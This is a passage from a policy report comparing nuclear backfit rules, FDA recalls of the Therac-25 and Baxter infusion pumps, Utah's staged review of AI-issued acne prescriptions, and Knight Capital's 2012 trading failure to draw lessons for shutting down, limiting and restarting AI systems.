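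The cost of the new rules is much harder to establish, because owners made many of the changes during construction. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares US reactors finished before the accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high, excluding interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Changing the design of a half-built plant is expensive, so the new rules very probably contributed to the increase.

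Construction costs were already climbing before 1979, and regulation was not the only cause. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. These findings weaken the claim that regulation alone made nuclear power too expensive to compete, but they don't show how much regulation added to costs, since a rule change halfway through a project can itself lead to extra supervision and idle workers.

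This argument is now shaping policy. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its rules, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The largest proposal came on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that one of its 17 measures would raise the threshold for the NRC to require design changes during construction. NRC officials said the package could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

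The first major reactor rule completed under the order came in October. It lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors (Hale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026). In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the wider loosening, arguing that the rush to power AI data centres was undermining nuclear safety standards.

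### When the regulator has to count the cost

A backfit is a change to a plant, or to how its owner runs it, that the NRC requires because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The eCFR's *Backfitting* requires the NRC to show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, and that this benefit justifies the direct and indirect costs, including installation and lost operating time.

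The test does not apply to backfits imposed before 21 October 1985, so most of the changes after Three Mile Island never had to pass it. For later backfits, the NRC can skip the cost test if a plant is breaking its licence or an existing rule, or if a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety that the law requires. The NRC must require any change necessary for adequate protection, whatever it costs. If the danger is urgent, the NRC can act first and write its justification afterwards.

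The exception's present form comes from a 1987 federal appeals court ruling, which Environmental Law Reporter summarises in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The court held that the NRC may not consider economic costs when it decides what counts as adequate protection. The agency adopted a revised rule in June 1988. The NRC (1998) described that rule as substantially unchanged, and its main test is still in force.

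Suppose the NRC wants every plant to add a third emergency pump. If two pumps already provide adequate protection, the agency has to weigh the extra safety against the price of the pump and the weeks of lost output. If new evidence shows that two pumps are not enough, owners must act whatever the price. They can usually choose the cheapest way to reach the required level of protection, so an owner might repair the existing pumps instead of adding a third.

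Much therefore depends on which measures the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, it put portable pumps and power supplies in that category and ordered them without a cost test. It later decided against requiring filters on the emergency vents of some reactors, after its staff found that the costs outweighed the benefits. Critics can fairly complain that a regulator able to redefine "adequate" can avoid the cost test when it likes, but without that power it would have to compare costs and benefits before it could deal with an obvious danger.

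### What AI regulators could borrow

Time-limited licence conditions would suit many AI systems. A bank's licence to use a payment assistant could require the program that checks payees to be working at all times. If the program failed, the bank would have an hour to repair it or switch off payments. No regulator would need to issue a shutdown order. The drafters would have to allow for the problem in *Issue 59*, where an abrupt stop could leave half-finished transactions that only the assistant's software can complete.

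The valve light at Three Mile Island showed that the command to close the valve had been sent, although the valve was still open. A dashboard that shows "payments stopped" for an AI payments assistant may likewise show only that someone sent the command. The clerk overseeing the assistant needs to see whether money is still leaving the bank, preferably from records the assistant cannot alter. The clerk also needs clear limits on overriding safeguards, because a person who can stop an AI system may also be able to switch off the program that keeps it safe. Laws on human oversight tend to treat the power to intervene as a protection rather than a risk.

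Nuclear safety limits are harder to copy for AI. Engineers know roughly how hot nuclear fuel can get before it fails, and can set the automatic shutdown below that point, but there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model's advice is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) borrows a method from nuclear engineering for estimating the chance of an accident. Assessors trace the paths from a hazard to a harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and record their evidence and assumptions. This would make a provider's safety claims easier to challenge. But nuclear analysts can draw on decades of failure records for pumps and valves, while AI assessors must rely much more on judgement, so their estimates are a weak basis for a legal limit that shuts a system down automatically.

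AI models are also updated too often for a regulator to hold a full licensing review for each update. The NRC already lets plant owners make minor changes without prior approval. Its July 2026 proposal would extend this to some changes in safety-analysis methods, if the owner checks them through an approved process. An AI regulator could likewise approve a provider's testing process and review only the updates that add new abilities or weaken a safeguard. This would work only if the provider honestly reported which updates those were.

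The NRC also regulates fewer than a hundred power reactors, each at a known site with its own inspectors. Far too many businesses use AI for a regulator to station two inspectors at each. It could do so at the few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but those inspectors would see little of how a bank or hospital uses the models.

A version of the backfit rule could protect AI companies from costly new requirements after every incident. Lawmakers would first have to define an adequate level of safety that companies must meet regardless of cost. The NRC worked out its definition over decades of licensing one kind of machine, the nuclear reactor. Without that baseline, an AI regulator could avoid cost-benefit studies by calling every new requirement essential, or a company could insist on a study while people were still being hurt.

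## Medicine: recalls of software-controlled devices

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died from their injuries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually required hardware that could stop the beam whatever the software did.

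When medical regulators take a faulty radiation machine out of use, patients halfway through treatment may have no substitute. Aviation regulators mostly avoid this problem because passengers booked on a grounded aircraft can usually take another flight.

### How software faults became overdoses

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed a far stronger electron beam because a metal target and a filter absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient could receive roughly a hundred times the intended dose.

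An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks that physically prevented it from operating in an unsafe state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left them out of the Therac-25. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) describes the Therac-25 as relying on the computer alone for safety. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, one person wrote the software over several years, reusing parts from an older machine and leaving very little documentation.

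Investigators traced the later accidents to two faults. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The screen showed the correction and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

A software counter caused the January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th step reset it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed a button at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable out of place.

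The operators had little chance of noticing the overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the strong beam overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, which then showed a low dose. The display falsely reassured operators, as the valve light had at Three Mile Island. Only the patients' reactions indicated how serious the problem was.

AECL also repaired the wrong part of the machine after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It then claimed that its repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

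The Therac-20 had the same software fault that caused the Tyler overdoses, but its hardware interlocks cut off the beam, so the fault only blew a fuse. The Therac-25 had no such interlocks, which makes the comparison close to a controlled experiment and strong evidence for safety hardware that works independently of the software.

### Interlocks as a condition of use

After the Tyler accidents, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and told AECL to submit a corrective action plan. Clinics went on treating patients while the two sides discussed it. As a temporary fix, AECL had the clinics disable the key that operators used to move back up the screen and edit an entry, but this did not address the fault that caused the next overdose, at Yakima.

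On 10 February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the machine for routine treatment until AECL had completed an approved plan. Clinics could still use it, with extreme caution, for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Canadian officials made a similar request, which stayed in place until August.

The FDA now wanted an interlock on the turntable as well as corrections to the software. An official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The final repairs therefore included two protections that did not depend on finding every fault. A sensor independently measured the turntable's position, and a circuit shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation.

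AECL's evidence needed close checking. Its quality assurance manager told clinics that the company had tested the changes but not documented the tests, and that two outside experts, whom he could not name, had reviewed the software. When AECL submitted test data, an FDA reviewer noticed that it showed the Tyler repair failing. AECL blamed a technician for filling in the form incorrectly and promised to repeat the test. A new safety analysis found four potentially hazardous parts of the machine that the plan had not covered, including the beam shutoff.

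AECL issued the final plan on 21 July 1987. That year, an FDA director wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe. A regulator could restart an AI system on the same reasoning if a separate device can measure the harm and stop it early.

### What the FDA can order today

Most recalls are voluntary. The company decides to correct or remove a device, tells its customers, and must report to the FDA within ten working days if it acted to reduce a risk to health. The FDA then ranks the recall by severity. It rated the Therac-25 recall Class I, which means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A company may correct a recalled device on site instead of removing it, for example with a software update.

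Companies have reasons to cooperate. The FDA can publish warnings, and it can ask a court to seize devices or ban their sale. In 1990 Congress also gave it a power to order recalls itself, in section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The procedure begins with a stop-use notice:

1. The FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death.
2. It orders the company to stop distributing the device immediately, and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it.
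3. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days of the order.
4. The FDA then cancels the order, leaves it in place or amends it to require a recall, with a timetable and progress reports.

The FDA may not use its power to order recalls to take devices from individual patients, who must receive a warning instead. It also may not remove a device from hospitals if it decides that removal would be more dangerous than continued use.

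The food and drug lawyer Shapiro (2010), in *It's Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall*, knew of no case in which the FDA had ordered a device recall under section 518. Shapiro thought the recall of Baxter's infusion pumps came closest. The power may still lead companies that know about it to recall devices sooner. But without such orders, regulators have little experience of how the full procedure works when a company resists.

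### Removing 200,000 pumps that hospitals needed

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. In 1999 the FDA began working to correct problems with the Colleague pump, made by the US healthcare company Baxter. The FDA seized some of the pumps in October 2005. In June 2006 Baxter accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and stopped selling the model in the United States.

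Hospitals kept the Colleague pumps they already had. The FDA's *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action* (2010) lists seven Class I recalls between 2005 and 2009, for problems including software defects and battery failures. In April 2010 Baxter proposed to begin another round of corrections in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA refused, and on 30 April it ordered Baxter to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in the country, as many as 200,000. It used a power in the consent decree, so it did not have to follow the section 518(e) procedure.

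Baxter's chief executive said the situation had "languished far beyond what it should have", as the Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010) reported. In its final order of 13 July, the FDA (2010) set this schedule:

| Time after the final order | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2 months | Baxter notifies all customers and sends them a guide to other pumps, including competitors' |
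| 4 months | Hospitals that still need their pumps certify why, and say when they expect to stop using them |
| Every 2 months | Baxter reports returns, refunds and replacements to the FDA |
| 24 months | Baxter completes all refunds and replacements |

A senior hospital manager or doctor had to sign the certificate, and Baxter had to stop servicing pumps at any hospital that did not return one. An increase in patients did not by itself count as a medical need.

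Owners could take a free replacement or a refund. The refund depended on the original price and how long the customer had owned the pump when the consent decree took effect:

Refund = price × (0.9 − months owned by June 2006 ÷ 120)

A hospital that had paid $5,000 for a pump in June 2005 would get $4,000, while one that had paid the same in June 2000 would get $1,500, the minimum for a basic pump. Baxter's replacement model had a list price of $4,300, so the second hospital would do better to take the free pump.

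Baxter recorded a $588 million charge, which The Gray Sheet's *Baxter recall bottom line* (2010) divides into $213 million in lost sales and $375 million in "cost of sales". That is about $2,900 for each of the 200,000 pumps. Baxter (2010) reported a net loss of $60 million for the quarter, compared with a profit of $518 million a year earlier. The charge excludes whatever hospitals themselves spent checking new pumps and retraining staff.

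An AI provider could disable its software for much less because it would have no machines to collect or destroy. Its customers would still need a replacement, and most of Baxter's obligations came from that need.

### When a shutdown harms patients

The FDA allowed two years for the transition because it feared a shortage of pumps. It had asked hospitals how long they needed and considered how quickly other manufacturers could supply pumps. Nurses can run a drip by hand or by gravity, but those methods carry their own risks, and in most situations a pump is the safest choice. During the transition, the FDA advised hospitals to have working spare pumps ready and to have someone stay with a high-risk patient if a pump failed.

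Some patients therefore spent up to two more years on pumps that the government considered defective. This was probably better than a sudden ban, but the FDA did not publish an estimate of how many patients either course would harm, so outsiders cannot tell whether one year would have been safer than two.

The same comparison applies to an AI system. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to put the most urgent brain scans at the top of a radiologist's list. After a faulty update, its mistakes seriously harm 4 patients in every 1,000. Without the tool, radiologists would read scans in order of arrival, and the delays would seriously harm 6 in every 1,000, so an immediate shutdown would make things worse. If extra radiologists could reduce the number harmed by delays to 2 in every 1,000, the hospital should switch the tool off as soon as they arrive.

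Nobody can make that comparison during an emergency unless the hospital has already measured how well its fallback works. A regulator could require the hospital to measure this before it depends on the tool, and again as staff numbers change.

A regulator without such figures can still avoid an all-or-nothing order. The Therac-25 restriction allowed exceptions for individual patients, and the Baxter order allowed them for hospitals that certified a need. An AI regulator could likewise bar new customers from a faulty system and let existing ones continue if they certify why they need it and when they will stop. Every customer might claim a need, so the certificates would have to expire.

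### How often AI-enabled devices are recalled

By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Radiology accounts for 78% of them. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The company does not have to test the device on patients first.

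*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls, and delays or losses of function for 44.

Companies began 79 of the recalls, or 43%, within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall can mean that some customers have yet to receive the correction, so a regulator can't assume that companies have completed the repairs they announced.

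After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The finding supports testing before release, but a later study makes the link look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall, after a median of 458 days. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the estimated difference was smaller and its range of uncertainty included no effect.

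Neither study isolates failures of the AI component. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware faults may explain much of this gap. Companies may also fix standalone software through updates they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data would miss these fixes.

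Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems among 43 recalled devices concerned use, such as people using the software in ways its maker had not expected. These problems affected 12 of the devices. A test of the AI model alone would not find them, so a regulator assessing whether people can control a system should watch ordinary staff use it.

### Approving software changes in advance

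In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another application. Significant changes outside the plan still need a new review.

The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices at the end of 2024, and TechTarget notes that the recommendations are not binding. In the guidance, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test each one, and the possible benefits and risks. The statute also lets the FDA require a company to meet performance standards for new versions and to notify people if a device stops working as intended under the plan.

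Suppose a company wants its scan-reading tool to work with a new model of scanner. Its plan could commit the company to retraining the tool on images from that scanner, testing it on a separate set of images, and releasing the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. If the new version fails the test, hospitals keep the old one.

The advantage is that the regulator and the company agree on the test before anyone knows the result. Such a plan is less useful after an accident, because the repair will often involve a change that nobody foresaw and that the plan is unlikely to cover.

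### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

A pilot program in Utah shows how a regulator can reduce human review gradually instead of deciding once whether an AI system is safe. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a health technology company, began a one-year trial in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system chooses among preapproved topical treatments. It can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

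ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

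Stage 1 lasts at least four weeks and stage 2 at least eight. To move on, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must give written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter intervals, with daily checks in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. It also reports Nolla's statement that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

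The agreement target is a reasonable test. If physicians would disagree with one prescription in ten on average, the system would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. The safety target is a much weaker test. If one patient in 200 would suffer a serious adverse event on average, there is about a 61% chance of seeing no such events in the first 100 patients. Over 500 patients, that chance falls to about 8%. Acne creams are a low-risk place to start, but a pilot with stronger drugs would need larger early stages.

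Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since physicians may defer to a recommendation they have already seen. Having them write their own prescription first would be a better test. Utah's AI office says in its *Regulatory Relief Process* that companies should publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often human reviewers disagree with one another. This comparison is useful because a 5% disagreement rate with the AI is less worrying if two dermatologists differ in 8% of cases than if they almost never differ.

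In stage 3 a fault could go unnoticed for some time. If it led to five wrong prescriptions in a month, and none caused a reported side effect, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. With twenty, the chance of missing them all drops to 12%. But the company saves a lot of labour, because physicians' reviews per prescription fall from two in stage 1 to one in stage 2 and about a tenth in stage 3.

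Companies in the programme also send the state monthly data on performance and safety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. The agreement also states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

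Utah can relax only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. If it is, the FDA could use its recall powers even though the state had allowed the system. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) calls the state's programme controversial and notes that its three newest pilots, including Nolla's, could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review.

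A regulator could also use the stages as a condition for restarting a system after an accident. The repaired system would return to stage 1, with a person approving every decision, and regain independence as it performs well. The company would pay for much more review at first, but patients would regain the service sooner than under a complete ban. The regulator should decide in advance which results would send the system back a stage, because a company that has just cut its reviewing staff will be reluctant to rehire them.

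## Securities trading: Knight Capital and mandatory kill switches

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault flooded the market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A regulator could hardly have found the fault and issued a shutdown order in that time. Securities law therefore requires trading firms to build limits into their systems, so that software blocks a bad order before any person has to react.

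### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to stock exchanges. SMARS received a "parent" order, say to buy 10,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders until it had bought them all. In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, the setting on an order that told SMARS which function to run.

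Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which would now send child orders indefinitely.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, gives this sequence:

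1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.
3. The market opened at 9:30 a.m. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg.
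4. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from.
5. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers still had Power Peg too, and new orders now activated it there.
6. Knight stopped sending the orders about 45 minutes after the trouble began.

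By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

The e-mails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the missed server. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

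Knight's staff went back to the previous version of the software before they had found the cause of the fault. That version contained the cause, so the fault spread. An AI provider that reverts to an earlier model in an emergency runs a similar risk if the surrounding software has changed since the two were last tested together.

### What a limit would have stopped

Knight's loss averages $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, a firm would reach the $100 million damage threshold in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in about ten minutes.

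Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so a working limit would have stopped SMARS in under a second. The table assumes that the positions grew steadily and that Knight lost a constant share of their value, about 7 cents on each dollar.

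| What stops the orders | Time taken | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| A $100 million limit | 41 seconds | $100 million | $6.9 million |
| A person, after five minutes | 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The first three loss figures are probably too high, because smaller trades move prices less. Even so, a limit fifty times looser than Knight's own would have worked far better than an employee who found the fault and stopped the system within five minutes.

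A hard $2 million limit might also have halted legitimate trading on a busy day, because other kinds of trades passed through the same account. The SEC pointed to a more precise check, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system already detected that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to SMARS.

Knight relied instead on staff watching a monitoring program. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which is when they most needed it. One trading group at Knight had some strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

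### The US market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The agency gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

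At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. By one estimate, this "naked access" accounted for 38% of daily US share trading. The rule ended the practice. Before an order reaches the market, a broker with direct market access must now block it if it would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit, or if it appears to be an error or a duplicate. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself so that customers can't loosen them.

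The SEC lets each firm choose the size of its limits, as long as they are appropriate. This suits an industry with both very large and very small brokers, but a firm can be tempted to set its limits so high that they never interfere with trading.

Each firm must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were adequate.

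Certification gives senior managers a reason to ask questions, but a correctly worded certificate would not have stopped any of Knight's orders. A regulator would learn more by having the firm send a test order above its limit and checking whether the system blocks it.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

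Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its losses from the failure. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it installed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents.

Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations, or alternatives that the consultant accepted. The consultant then had to certify that the controls were reasonably designed, and return within 180 days to check how they worked in practice. Knight paid the consultant but could not dismiss them without the agency's approval. The order did not require Knight to stop trading during the review. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement where a temporary limit makes it safe to keep a system running meanwhile.

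### The EU's kill function

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the rest.

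Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because millions of them had already become trades and Power Peg kept sending more. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm itself without causing disorder in the market, and to plan how to manage the positions left behind. A firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. Once the strategy reaches that limit, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

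Several of the other requirements correspond closely to what went wrong at Knight:

| Failure at Knight | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews each material change, and the firm records who made and approved it |
| Knight did not retest Power Peg after moving its counter | The firm tests each substantial update, away from its live systems |
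| Staff ignored the warning e-mails | Alerts appear within five seconds, and both the trader and independent risk staff monitor the trading |
| The account limit did not block orders | Automatic controls block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume |
| Staff had no procedure for incidents | The firm plans for shutdowns, trains staff and tests the arrangements every year |

Firms must also assess themselves once a year, which includes testing whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) check it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any faults it found. This is more demanding than signing a certificate, although the firm is still judging its own work.

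### Who can pull the switch

The firm acts first, usually through an automatic limit. The EU regulation also requires the firm's compliance staff to have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does, so stopping the algorithm does not depend solely on a trader who may want to keep trading.

A broker that lets clients trade through its connection must be able to stop their orders and suspend their access. Under a separate standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges can suspend a member and cancel its outstanding orders, on their own initiative or after the regulator steps in. But an exchange can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual strategy. Each of Knight's orders came from a known member and could have been genuine.

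Regulators are usually the slowest to act. EU firms must ensure the authorities can reach their monitoring staff at any time, so an official can at least telephone someone able to stop the trading. In the United States, the SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days. To stop Knight this way, it would have had to suspend everyone's trading in 154 stocks.

### What the controls cost

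In 2010 the SEC expected its rule to cover 1,375 firms. It estimated that they would spend $114.4 million setting up the controls and $112.9 million a year running them, or about $83,000 per firm at the start and $82,000 a year afterwards. The annual figure per firm includes $20,275 for five hours of the chief executive's time.

These averages cover firms with very different costs. In its example, the agency assumed that 5% of firms would build a system from scratch, at about $303,000 each including legal and compliance work. The others would upgrade their existing systems for about $72,000 each.

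Commenters on the proposal expected much higher costs. One put the technology alone at $500,000 to $1 million a year, another put it at more than $2 million, and a third thought compliance would cost 10 to 20 times the official figure. The SEC replied that its averages were low because most firms already had most of the controls. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since even the SEC's estimate for a firm with none of the controls was well below the commenters' figures.

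The SEC's *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* (2025) estimates the current recurring cost at about $46 million a year for 500 firms, or $92,000 each. Staff time accounts for $35.8 million, and hardware and software for $10.25 million. The hardware and software figure is $20,500 per firm, the same as in 2010, so it is unlikely to reflect what firms spend today. The EU regulation contains no cost figures.

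Knight's loss equals about ten years of this recurring cost, so if the SEC's estimate is right, the rule pays for itself by preventing one such failure every decade. If each of the 500 firms instead spends $1 million a year, the rule has to prevent slightly more than one such failure a year to break even. Neither calculation includes the effect of slower trading, which the SEC acknowledged but did not quantify. Knight's loss also overstates the harm to the economy, because some of that money went to traders who got better prices than they otherwise would have.

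### Applying the rules to AI

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, assessed ten firms that trade with their own money. It measured them against the British version of the EU standard and found that all ten had adequate limits on orders.

Most of the weaknesses were in the work people do around those limits. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and some firms had outdated policies or unsophisticated tests. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to ensure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

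The FCA's review did not discuss AI specifically, but the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, did so in February 2026. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats AI trading as subject to the existing rules, although those rules do not mention AI. Under the briefing, firms should cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. The rules still apply when a person approves each order if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity.

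ESMA also warned that a firm may adjust an AI model many times, each time too slightly to require a new test, until the model behaves quite differently from the one it tested. The briefing doesn't define when small changes add up to a large one. One solution would be to compare each new version with the last fully tested version rather than with the previous one.

The briefing is stricter about limits, saying firms must have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override. Any change to these blocks should involve risk and compliance staff. Firms should also check that child orders do not add up to more than their parent order, a check that would have caught the fault at Knight. Such limits are easier to enforce than the request for an explanation.

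ESMA expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend trading without that company's consent. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes' guide to ESMA's briefing, advises firms to use their contracts to secure enough control over such algorithms.

Neither regulator's document extends these controls to AI agents that make payments, such as the bank's payment assistant. ESMA's guidance covers orders for financial instruments, such as shares, and the FCA's covers trading firms. Similar controls would still suit the assistant. Limiting it to fifty payments an hour, of up to £200 each, would cap mistaken payments at £10,000 an hour.

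### Harm that stays below the limit

Limits work well in trading because every order has a price and a quantity, and the firm can block it before it takes effect. The firm also knows how much it can afford to lose. Blocking a good order by mistake usually does little harm, and is less risky than mistakenly stopping a hospital's AI tool, because the customer can resend the order or use another broker. The software can therefore block an order merely because it looks wrong.

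A slow fault can stay below any practical limit. Suppose the payment assistant makes fifty payments an hour and each hour sends one, worth £100, to the wrong account. That is 1% of the hourly limit, but it adds up to £876,000 over a year of continuous use. A limit low enough to stop it would also block nearly every legitimate payment. The bank would have to find the fault by checking its records or following up complaints.

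The EU regulation deals with market manipulation in a similar way, because each order in a manipulative scheme may look normal. Firms must run a surveillance system that searches for patterns across many orders and produces alerts by the next trading day. Staff must then investigate and judge whether the pattern is manipulation, which takes far longer than blocking an order.

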